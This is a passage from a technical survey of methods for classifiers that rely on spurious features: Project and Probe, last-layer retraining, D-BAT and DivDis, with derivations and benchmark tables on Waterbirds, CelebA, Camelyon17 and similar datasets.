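$$\Pi_i=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_S}\big[\ell(v\cdot f(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to } v\perp\Pi_j\text{ for all }j<i.$$

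The probing step fits a linear classifier $g$ to these $d$ projected features on the target sample:

$$g=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_T}\big[\ell(g(\Pi f(x)),y)\big].$$

Only the probing step uses target data. A user can therefore compute the projection once and reuse it for several target distributions.

No single direction has to separate the bird from the background, because a combination of directions can. In the DFR example, the two features have ERM weights of 1 and 1.5, so the first direction, scaled to unit length, is $(0.55, 0.83)$ and the orthogonal one is $(0.83,-0.55)$. Neither isolates the bird, but 0.55 times the first plus 0.83 times the second gives $(1,0)$, which uses only the bird. Labelled target examples can be used to find this combination.

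Chen and colleagues analyse the choice of $d$ as a trade-off between bias and variance. Let $w_T^*$ be the best linear classifier for the target data, $P_d$ the projection onto the first $d$ directions and $M$ the number of target labels. For a loss with upper bound $B$, the fitted classifier's excess loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\big\|(I-P_d)\,w_T^*\big\|_2+\frac{\sqrt d+B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt M}.$$

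The first term is the bias, the part of the best target classifier that lies outside the chosen directions. The second term is the variance, which grows with $d$ and does not depend on the shift. With 16 target labels, $\sqrt{d/M}$ is 0.25 for one direction, 1 for 16 and 8 for all 1,024. Random directions would also reduce the variance, but 16 random directions out of 1,024 would leave about 99% of the bias. Directions that predict source labels can leave much less of it if the shift is small, and a single direction is enough if there is no shift.

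The experiments support this. One direction worked best on target distributions that kept the spurious correlation of Waterbirds or CelebA. Using more directions worked better on distributions made up of minority groups, and it required more target labels.

Chen and colleagues tested Project and Probe with 2 to 128 labels per class on Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and a dataset of image collages. It was best or tied for best at every sample size, and they report improvements of 5–15% over earlier methods such as an ordinary refit of the last layer, which uses all the features and the same target labels. They give exact figures for two harder datasets, Living17 (animal photographs with unfamiliar subtypes) and FMoW (satellite images). The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

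| Target labels per class | Living17, ordinary refit | Living17, Project and Probe | FMoW, ordinary refit | FMoW, Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

On Living17, the advantage almost disappears after the first label, and with five labels per class a random projection also reaches 99.2%. The advantage persists with more labels on FMoW, although accuracy there remains low.

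These label counts exclude the data used for model selection. Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate, the regularisation strength and $d$ on a separate labelled validation set from the target distribution, and they describe tuning without such data as an open problem. The search over $d$ also favours their method, because one of the options was 1,024, which keeps every direction in a network with 1,024 features and so amounts to an ordinary refit. With enough validation data, Project and Probe should therefore rarely do much worse than the baseline. DivDis also uses a few target labels, but it uses them to choose between finished predictors instead of fitting new weights.

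Orthogonal directions do not guarantee different features, particularly when the features are completely correlated. Suppose the bird and background features are equal in every source image. The first direction then averages them. The orthogonal direction that would separate them is their difference, which is zero on all the source data. The source loss is no lower for this direction than for hundreds of uninformative ones, so it may not be included when $d$ is small. Real representations are less symmetrical and spread each feature over many coordinates, which may explain why the method still worked on the collages, although it needed more directions there.

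### Features that the frozen network lacks

Refitting the last layer cannot recover a feature that the frozen network never learned. If two inputs with different labels have the same representation, every classifier built on it gives them the same output. A linear classifier also requires the information to lie along some direction in the representation. Gourabathina and colleagues state this limit for MARLA, and it also applies to DFR, SELF, AFR and Project and Probe.

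The clearest example is the cars and trucks under complete correlation. The refit had balanced groups and correct labels, but the network had learned little about vehicles because the digit already predicted every training label. A larger sample does not necessarily solve this problem. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on 1.2 million images with altered textures to make it classify by shape. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%.

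Sometimes the network computes a useful feature in an earlier layer and loses it before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from all layers and fits the classifier to those. It reports significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Learning a feature that is absent from every layer still requires changing the network itself.

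## Training models to disagree on unlabelled test data

Unlabelled target inputs can help train a network to use features that ERM would ignore. As with the cow in the desert, predictors that fit the source labels equally well can disagree on target inputs, and we can detect this disagreement without target labels. We can therefore train several such predictors, hoping that one relies on the invariant feature.

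Two research groups developed this idea at about the same time. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains separate networks one after another. DivDis, by Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several outputs. The most important difference between the two methods is how they measure disagreement.

### A bound on the unknown target loss

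D-BAT comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies learning from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of functions with the lowest possible source loss, and let $L_T(f,g)$ be the expected loss of $f$ on target inputs when $g$ supplies the labels. The true target labels come from an unknown function $g_T$. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some function $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}^*$ also labels the target data correctly. For any classifier $f_1$,

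$$L_T(f_1,g_T)=L_T(f_1,f^*)\le\max_{f_2\in\mathcal{F}^*}L_T(f_1,f_2).$$

The equality holds because $f^*$ and $g_T$ agree on target inputs, and the inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set of functions that includes $f^*$. The right-hand side contains no target labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled target inputs by searching for a function that fits the source data and disagrees with $f_1$ as much as possible on those inputs.

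Suppose that 40 of 100 target photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. If every function in $\mathcal{F}^*$ classifies the familiar combinations correctly, it can differ from a background classifier only on those 40 photographs. The upper bound on the background classifier's target error is then 40%, which is also its actual error.

This bound is a version of the generalised discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ for the purposes of learning. The usual definitions take the maximum over all functions the learner can represent. Restricting the maximum to functions that fit the source data tightens the bound when the source and target tasks are closely related.

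Still, the bound gives little assurance for large networks. A flexible network can fit the source data and assign any label to any new image, so the maximum error is 100%. The bound also concerns $f_1$ and does not imply that $f_2$, the function that disagrees with it, is correct. D-BAT depends on training to find a fairly simple $f_2$ that disagrees because it uses another feature.

### The D-BAT procedure

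For two classes, D-BAT works as follows:

1. Train a network $f_1$ on the source data with ERM and freeze it.
2. Start a second network $f_2$ from new weights. At each step, draw labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.
3. Update $f_2$ to reduce its source loss and its agreement with $f_1$ on the target inputs.
4. Use the network with the higher validation accuracy, or average the predictions of both.

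With $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ for the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class, the agreement loss on a target input is

$$A(x)=-\log\big(p_1(x)(1-p_2(x))+(1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a label drawn from the first network's prediction differs from one drawn independently from the second's. The second network minimises the source loss plus $\alpha A(x)$ over the target inputs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

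For example, suppose $f_1$ gives a landbird on water a 0.9 probability of being a waterbird. The loss is 1.71 if $f_2$ also outputs 0.9, 0.69 if it outputs 0.5, and 0.20 if it outputs 0.1. $f_2$ can achieve a low loss on many such images, without making errors on the source data, by using the bird instead of the background.

D-BAT trains each additional network with the agreement loss averaged over all the earlier ones. When there are more than two classes, it groups them into the class that one of the networks predicts and all the others.

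Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but found that this was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complex predictors, losing the simple one that ERM would have found. They prefer to keep the ERM solution in the set because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is spurious.

In a small model, the method provably finds the feature that the first network did not learn. Colour $c$ and shape $s$ are binary, and both equal the label in the source data. The first network has learned to output $c$. In the proof, the disagreement loss depends only on the combinations that never occur in the source data, $(c,s)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The second network minimises this loss by outputting 0 for $(1,0)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$. Since it also has to fit the source data, it outputs $s$ in all four cases. The result requires unlabelled inputs in which colour and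 shape conflict.

### The DivDis losses

DivDis uses a single feature extractor with $N$ linear classifiers on top, called heads. The default is two. Unlike last-layer retraining, it trains the features together with the heads, so the disagreement loss can change what the network represents. Training minimises

$$\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i).$$

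The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is each head's standard cross-entropy classification loss on labelled source data. The other two terms use only unlabelled target inputs.

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}$ is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads. Let $p_{ij}(a,b)$ be the share of target inputs to which head $i$ gives label $a$ and head $j$ gives label $b$, and let $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ be the shares for each head separately. Then

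$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p_{ij}(a,b)\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

This is zero when the heads are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one head's label doesn't help predict the other's. In training, the method estimates these shares by averaging predicted probabilities over a batch of target inputs.

A head can also reach zero mutual information by giving every target image the same label. It could do this and still fit the source data if the network can tell target images from source images. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ discourages this by penalising the difference between a head's label proportions on the target set and a chosen distribution $p(y)$:

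$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i)=\sum_a p_i(a)\log\frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}.$$

If the user expects similar label proportions in both distributions, the source proportions are a natural choice for $p(y)$. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ERM step because the network processes both a source batch and a target batch.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the training process with points on a plane. The source data fill two opposite quadrants, so either a horizontal or a vertical boundary separates the classes. The target data fill all four quadrants. Two heads first learned nearly the same function as ERM, while their mutual information rose. After about 100 iterations, the mutual information began to fall and the heads moved towards different boundaries. With 20 linear heads, the learned boundaries covered the range between horizontal and vertical.

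### Two measures of disagreement on four images

An example with four target images shows how the two measures differ. Predictor A classifies by the background, predictor B classifies by the bird, and predictor C always gives the opposite label to A.

| Target image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | waterbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on land | landbird | waterbird | waterbird |
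| Landbird on water | waterbird | landbird | landbird |
| Landbird on land | landbird | landbird | waterbird |

The next table gives both losses for three pairs of predictors. D-BAT's loss is infinite when two completely certain predictors agree, so its column assumes that each predictor gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9. The mutual information column assumes completely certain predictors and uses natural logarithms.

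| Pair | Images on which they disagree | Average D-BAT loss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a copy of A | 0 of 4 | 1.71 | 0.69 |
| A and B | 2 of 4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| A and C | 4 of 4 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

D-BAT's loss is lowest for A and C, which disagree on every image. Their mutual information is at its maximum of $\log 2$, because A's label determines C's. A and B agree on two of the four images, so D-BAT penalises them on those images. Yet their mutual information is zero, because each combination of labels occurs exactly once.

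Lee and colleagues use opposite predictors to argue for mutual information. C relies on the background as much as A does, so the pair uses only one feature. On this set of four images, however, C is also not a realistic solution for D-BAT, because labelling waterbirds on water as landbirds increases the source loss. The second network can disagree with A without increasing that loss only on the two images with unfamiliar combinations of bird and background. If it disagrees with A on both, it gives the same labels as B.

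However, the pressure to disagree on the two familiar images still conflicts with the source loss. If $\alpha$ is too large, the second network may start to misclassify ordinary waterbirds on water. A large network may also distinguish the target images from the source images and reverse its output only on the target images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail this way, introducing a shortcut instead of a new feature.

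The D-BAT paper also objects to minimising mutual information. Suppose the unlabelled set contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The background and bird predictors then disagree on every image, so D-BAT prefers this pair. Minimising mutual information rules the pair out, because its mutual information is as high as possible. In a two-dimensional version of this task, minimising mutual information selected a diagonal boundary that mixes both features, while maximising disagreement selected the correct boundary. The paper adds that D-BAT's loss is a sum over single images and so works on small batches, whereas mutual information requires proportions computed over a large part of the data.

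Which measure works better depends on the target set. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the ideal second predictor disagrees with the first on every unlabelled input for D-BAT and on half of them for DivDis, and that each method loses accuracy when the true classifier does not fit its pattern. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose a method that encourages disagreement on only a subset of the unlabelled inputs.

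### Results for D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial datasets with complete correlation and three more natural ones. One artificial dataset consists of coloured digits, where every digit has its own colour. The other two stack a digit on a picture of clothing or a vehicle, like the images that Kirichenko and colleagues used. In the target data, the colour or the stacked digit is random, so only the digit's shape or the picture predicts the label.

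They also varied the source of the unlabelled images, which came from the test distribution in one set of experiments and from a different distribution in the other. For the vehicles, for example, the images from the different distribution paired digits with frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes, but included no cars or trucks. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent for a single network, with ERM before the arrow and D-BAT after it.

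| Dataset | Unlabelled images from the test distribution | Unlabelled images from another distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 |
| Digits and clothes | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 → 88.7 | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |

The ERM scores for coloured digits differ because the second experiment used only five of the ten digits for training and testing. Its unlabelled images showed the other five in random colours.

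Under complete correlation, ERM was close to random guessing and D-BAT did much better. The gain was smallest for vehicles, the hardest pictures, and most of that gain disappeared when the unlabelled set had no cars or trucks. To disagree about a photograph of a frog, a model must use some feature of the photograph, but that feature may not separate cars from trucks.

The gains on natural data are less consistent. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles. D-BAT gained 0.7 points there with images in the test style, which is within the variation between runs, and nothing with images in another style. Pagliardini and colleagues still call the improvement significant on all the natural datasets. The 2.7-point gain on Waterbirds is in average accuracy, so it does not show how much the worst group improved.

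The largest gain on a natural dataset is on Camelyon17, but the best value of $\alpha$ there was only $10^{-6}$. At this weight, the disagreement term's gradient at the network's output is no larger than the gradient from a source image that the network already classifies correctly with 99.9999% probability. Such a weak term seems unlikely to have raised accuracy by almost 13 points on its own, although the reported variation over three runs was small.

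Across all experiments, the chosen values of $\alpha$ ranged from $10^{-6}$ to 1. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that large networks easily find ways to disagree without using new features. They also found that weaker penalties work better when the unlabelled data resemble the source data, because $f_1$ may then be right about most of the unlabelled examples.

Disagreement between the trained networks can also help identify doubtful inputs. The average of two confident but opposite predictions is close to 50%, so the ensemble becomes uncertain about inputs whose labels the source data do not determine. In one experiment, networks learned five CIFAR-10 classes and used images of the other five as unlabelled data. On images of other objects from CIFAR-100, a D-BAT ensemble of four networks gave its top class a probability below 0.7 in most cases, while an ordinary ensemble gave many probabilities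 above 0.9. Accuracy on the five known classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensemble. This use of disagreement needs no target labels, but it does not classify the doubtful inputs.

### Choosing a head in DivDis

After diversification, DivDis has several heads that fit the source data about equally well, so source accuracy cannot show which one to use. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose.

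**Active querying** ranks the target inputs by the total difference between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i\ne j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$. A person labels the $m$ inputs with the largest totals, and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on them. DivDis uses this method by default, with $m=16$.

**Random querying** uses a random sample of target inputs instead. The annotator can label these before training, because the sample does not depend on the heads. However, the heads will agree on some of these images, and labels for those cannot help to choose between heads.

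**Inspection of source data** requires no target labels. A heat-map method such as Grad-CAM marks the parts of an image that most affect each head's output, and a person compares these with the parts that should matter. Existing outlines of the objects could automate the comparison. For the stacked digits and photographs, one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, even though both predicted the same label. This approach works only if the person already knows which part of the image should matter and the two features occupy different places, so it would be of little use for choosing between colour and shape in a coloured digit.

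For random querying, Lee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of labels. If the best of $N$ heads has a target error lower than the next best by $\Delta$, then

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels identify it with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two heads and a 5% chance of failure, this gives about 35 labels if the errors differ by 50 percentage points, and about 880 if they differ by 10. The number does not depend on the size of the network.

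The bound is conservative. If the bird head is always right and the background head is right on half of the images, 16 random labels fail to separate them only if the background head is right on all 16, which has a probability of one in 65,536. Active querying needs even fewer labels, because on a two-class task exactly one of two heads is right wherever they disagree. For stacked digits and photographs, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying worked with 32.

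The ranking resembles older methods in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes query-by-committee, which rules out some candidate functions using inputs on which the candidates disagree. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) explains the CAL algorithm, which requests labels only where the functions that still fit the data disagree. Unlike these methods, DivDis first trains the candidates to disagree.

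That extra step matters when a spurious feature is strong. A common alternative is to request labels for the inputs a single model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails under spurious correlations, because the model's uncertainty also depends on the spurious feature. An ERM network may be very confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird, so no label is requested for that image. Two heads that use different features may both be confident about the image, but because they disagree, it ranks near the top of the images to label.

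### DivDis under complete correlation

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on the datasets that Lee and colleagues modified to have complete correlation. For CelebA, the spurious attribute is in brackets.

| Task | Random guessing | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 50.0 | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth (lipstick) | 50.0 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
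| CelebA-CC, attractive (smiling) | 50.0 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 50.0 | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC, heavy make-up (big lips) | 50.0 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 33.3 | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, but the comparison favours it because ERM and Group DRO received no target data. DivDis did worse than ERM on the wavy-hair task. ERM already did fairly well there, which suggests that hair was easy for the network to learn and a second feature was less necessary.

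Comparing DivDis with ensembles on Waterbirds-CC is a better test of what diversification contributes. An ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using target labels to choose between the two networks raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Networks that differ only in their random starting point tend to learn the same spurious feature, which leaves no good predictor to choose. A version of Teney and colleagues' method, which diversifies on source data alone, scored 33.4%.

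The ensemble's score is oddly high compared with the 7.0% for a single ERM network. Averaging two similar networks should not make such a difference, so the training set-ups probably differed. The gap between DivDis and every alternative is still much larger than this discrepancy.

Removing the label-proportion term lowered DivDis to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC and from 71.5% to 67.6% on MultiNLI-CC, but made almost no difference on the open-mouth task. On Waterbirds, the term may discourage reliance on the background as well as prevent constant predictions. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the source images, but half of the validation backgrounds are water, so a head that uses only the background would label half of the target images as waterbirds. If $p(y)$ equals the source proportions, the term penalises that head and barely affects one that uses the bird.

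On images that stack a digit with a photograph, where the two were completely correlated in the source data, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, while ERM, Group DRO and JTT did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The methods performed similarly once the source data included enough mismatched pairs. DivDis's score is close to D-BAT's 73.3% on its own version of the task, but the two research teams trained separate networks, so the small difference is not informative.

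Lee and colleagues also tested whether DivDis can find more than two features. They combined four small images in each input: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each image alone predicted the label in the source data. They tested every head on data in which only one of the images determined the label, and recorded the best head's accuracy for each image. The upper bound is the accuracy of a model trained with knowledge of which image was relevant. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

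| Relevant image | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 66.5 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 62.5 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Photograph | 51.5 | 53.4 | 68.7 |

Four heads did better than two, but no head learned much about the photograph. The upper bound was low because the images in the collage were only eight pixels wide. On larger versions, four heads again reached only 52.7% for the photograph. Statistically independent heads do not necessarily each specialise in one of the available features, and they are still most likely to miss the hard ones.

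### Label efficiency compared with last-layer retraining

On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways to use 4 to 128 labelled target examples. One added minority-group examples to the source data and trained with ERM. The other applied Deep Feature Reweighting to a group-balanced sample of the same size. DivDis with four labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128. DivDis also beat both when the images to label were chosen at random, so the result does not depend on choosing them actively.

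The difference comes from what the labels are used for. Choosing between two finished heads is a single binary decision, while refitting the last layer requires a weight for every feature. DivDis uses the unlabelled data to narrow the choice before anyone provides a target label.

The experiment therefore shows that DivDis needs fewer labels, but not that it needs less target data overall. DivDis received the whole target validation set without labels, while neither alternative used unlabelled images. However, unlike DivDis, both alternatives required group labels for their labelled examples.

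ERM features may still be usable under complete correlation, since the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on such data still recognised birds on grey backgrounds. With several hundred balanced labels, last-layer retraining may well match DivDis on this dataset. Choosing between fixed heads also limits DivDis, because more labels will not help if no head uses the right feature. Last-layer retraining can at least combine partial information from many features.

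### Results on natural shifts and standard benchmarks

On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from an unseen hospital. NoisyStudent, the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data, reached 86.7%. It trains a network on its own predicted labels for unlabelled images while adding distortions to the inputs. Lee and colleagues copied the scores of the other methods from an earlier benchmark study. The standard deviations were 1.8 points for DivDis and 1.7 for NoisyStudent, so DivDis is probably better, but not by a large margin.

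The two diversification methods scored similarly here. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from the validation hospital. DivDis used the benchmark's unlabelled validation images, so its 90.4% is more comparable to D-BAT's 88.8%.

Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the pneumothorax problem, in which a classifier may detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Among patients without drains, DivDis had an AUC of 0.737 and ERM 0.717. Among patients with drains, DivDis had 0.902 and ERM 0.904. Both differences are in the direction expected if DivDis relies less on drains, but the improvement for patients without drains is small.

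This experiment also used more information than the method formally requires. The researchers sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which means someone had already marked the drains. A hospital that did not suspect that drains were a shortcut could not have prepared such a sample.

On standard Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% or 85.6%, depending on how the researchers tuned it. On standard CelebA it reached only 55.0%, far below Group DRO (88.9%) and Deep Feature Reweighting (88.3%), but higher than the other methods in the same comparison when all were tuned without group labels.

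The objective may explain the poor result on CelebA. About one in seven people in the dataset is blond. If two heads each output "blond" for one image in seven and are statistically independent, they disagree on about a quarter of the images. One of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so at least one head must have an error rate of 12% or more, compared with an average of about 5% for ERM. Two heads therefore cannot be both independent and accurate if the unlabelled faces have the same distribution as the source data, as they do in CelebA's validation set.

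Gender also cannot replace hair colour as a predictor in CelebA, because most of the women are not blond. It is still a spurious feature that makes a classifier less accurate for blond men. Lee and colleagues state that DivDis will not produce diverse functions when only one function can achieve a low training loss. Standard CelebA seems close to this case, while Waterbirds-CC clearly has two such functions.

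### The target data behind these results

The description "unlabelled target data plus a few labels" covers several different arrangements. The table lists what the methods received in the main experiments.

| Experiment | Unlabelled inputs | Labels used for selection |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds | Validation images with balanced backgrounds | Labels of the validation set |
| D-BAT, Camelyon17 | Images from the test hospital or the validation hospital | Labels of the validation set |
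| DivDis, benchmarks with complete correlation | The original target validation set | 16 target labels |
| DivDis, stacked digits and photographs | Validation images in random pairs | One target label |
| DivDis, pneumothorax | Validation images, half of them with drains | 16 target labels |

D-BAT's training loss needs no target labels, but the experiments used many for model selection. On Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by the two networks' average accuracy on 1,199 validation images, then kept the better network. DivDis needs 16 labels to choose a head. For the artificial datasets, the validation images also had random colours or digits. Nobody knows how well D-BAT would have done with 16 labels, though it should not need many more than DivDis to choose between two networks.

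The Waterbirds validation set suits DivDis unusually well because its backgrounds are balanced, so a head that predicts the bird and a head that predicts the background have close to zero mutual information, as in the four-image example. A random sample from a real application might contain few mismatched images, which would leave any measure of disagreement with few useful examples.

Pagliardini and colleagues tried to generate the unlabelled inputs from the source data. For each training point, they searched for a small change that made the two predictors disagree as much as possible. This worked for points on a plane, but they report that it fails for images and deep networks. Tiny changes to the pixels are usually enough to make two networks disagree, even if both rely on the same feature.

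## How the choice of unlabelled data and pretrained model decides the result

D-BAT and DivDis both need unlabelled inputs in which the spurious and invariant features conflict. Benoit and colleagues varied how common these inputs are, and then varied the network while keeping the data fixed. They describe an unlabelled set by its spurious ratio,

$$s=\Pr_{x\sim D_u}\big[h_{\mathrm{sp}}(x)=h^*(x)\big],$$

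where $D_u$ is the distribution of the unlabelled inputs, $h_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is a rule that uses only the spurious feature and $h^*$ gives the correct labels. For the background rule, $s$ is 0.95 in the Waterbirds training set and 0.5 in the balanced validation set. At $s=0$, the rule is wrong on every input.

They also built DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its predictors one after another, as D-BAT does, so that it differs from D-BAT mainly in its disagreement loss. In every comparison they assumed that someone picks the best trained predictor. The figures therefore show how well that predictor performs, and a user choosing with only a few target labels might pick a worse one.

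### The correlation in the unlabelled set

The correct classifier disagrees with the spurious rule on a fraction $1-s$ of the unlabelled inputs. The table shows the two losses for this pair of predictors when the classes are equally common. As in the four-image example, the D-BAT row uses predicted probabilities of 0.9, and the mutual information row uses probabilities of 0 or 1.

| Spurious ratio $s$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
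|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT loss | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

D-BAT's loss is lowest at $s=0$, while mutual information is lowest at $s=0.5$. Above $s=0.5$, fewer than half of the inputs have conflicting features, so two predictors agree too often to be independent if both classify the familiar combinations correctly. The mutual information loss therefore encourages errors on familiar inputs, as D-BAT's loss does at any $s$ above zero.

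Benoit and colleagues proved the effect for linear classifiers on a square with source data in two opposite quadrants, as in the illustration by Lee and colleagues. The correct label depends on a point's horizontal position, and the first predictor is the spurious rule, which uses the vertical position. At $s=0$, D-BAT's second predictor is the correct classifier. The second boundary of DivDis-Seq makes an angle with the horizontal axis of

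$$\beta(s)=90^\circ-\arctan\frac{1-2s}{1-s}\qquad(0\le s\le 0.5).$$

The correct angle is 90°. The formula gives 45° at $s=0$, 56° at $s=0.25$ and 90° at $s=0.5$. On points spread evenly over the square, boundaries at these angles have error rates of 25%, 17% and 0%.

According to the proof, D-BAT at $s=0.5$ learns the exact opposite of the spurious rule and so misclassifies every source example. This step is less convincing because it assumes completely certain predictors. A single agreement then gives an infinite loss, but the cross-entropy of a misclassified source example would be infinite too. The experiments support the conclusion better. With ordinary probabilities, D-BAT's boundary rotated towards the reversed rule as $s$ rose, and a small nonlinear network misclassified some of its training data at $s=0.25$ and $s=0.5$.

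The same pattern appeared with stacked digits and photographs under complete correlation. D-BAT was most accurate at $s=0$, and DivDis and DivDis-Seq at $s=0.5$. A method lost up to 30 points of accuracy away from its best ratio. As $s$ approached 1, every method fell to the 50% expected from guessing. Digits stacked with clothes gave similar results.

These experiments used strong disagreement penalties, with a D-BAT weight of 5, higher than any that Pagliardini and colleagues chose. A weaker penalty might have conflicted less with the source loss. However, the pattern remained when Benoit and colleagues used balanced validation data to choose the best weight for each value of $s$.

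The effect was much smaller on faces. The next table gives average test accuracy in per cent on a version of CelebA in which gender and hair colour are completely correlated in the source data.

| Method | $s=0$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but lost less than two points at the other method's best ratio. DivDis-Seq also matched D-BAT at $s=0$, where D-BAT should have had the advantage. Scores were 10 to 13 points lower when the unlabelled set had no conflicting inputs. For data like these, whether the unlabelled set contains conflicting inputs matters more than the choice of disagreement loss.

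### Diversity without generalisation

Even a suitable unlabelled set leaves many labellings possible, because a flexible network can give new images any labels. With two classes, 20 images can be labelled in over a million ways, and two predictors cover at most two of them.

Benoit and colleagues proved that the predictors in a large, diverse set can all be inaccurate. For suitable $N$, such as any power of two, there are $2N-1$ labellings of $N$ images that are each at most 50% accurate, and any two of them agree on at most half of the images. The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of binary strings that differ from each other in at least half of their positions.

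The four Waterbirds combinations give $N=4$ and seven such labellings. One follows the background, one outputs "waterbird" whenever bird and background match, and one always outputs "waterbird". The other four are the opposites of these three and of the correct labelling. Each of the seven is right on at most two of the four images.

The theorem shows that such sets exist, but training might never find them. Benoit and colleagues tested this with an agreement score, which measures how often two networks trained on the same labelling from different starting weights agree on new inputs. A labelling that networks learn consistently gets a high score. On Waterbirds, random labels for the new images scored 0.55, the correct labels 0.84, and the labellings from D-BAT and DivDis between 0.86 and 0.91. The two methods had therefore found patterns that networks learn easily, though not necessarily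 the correct one. With ImageNet pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis.

### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. The table shows six of them, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home, in per cent. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MAE, DINO and MoCo-v2 are ways to pretrain on images without class labels. All pretraining used ImageNet.

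| Network | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, class labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
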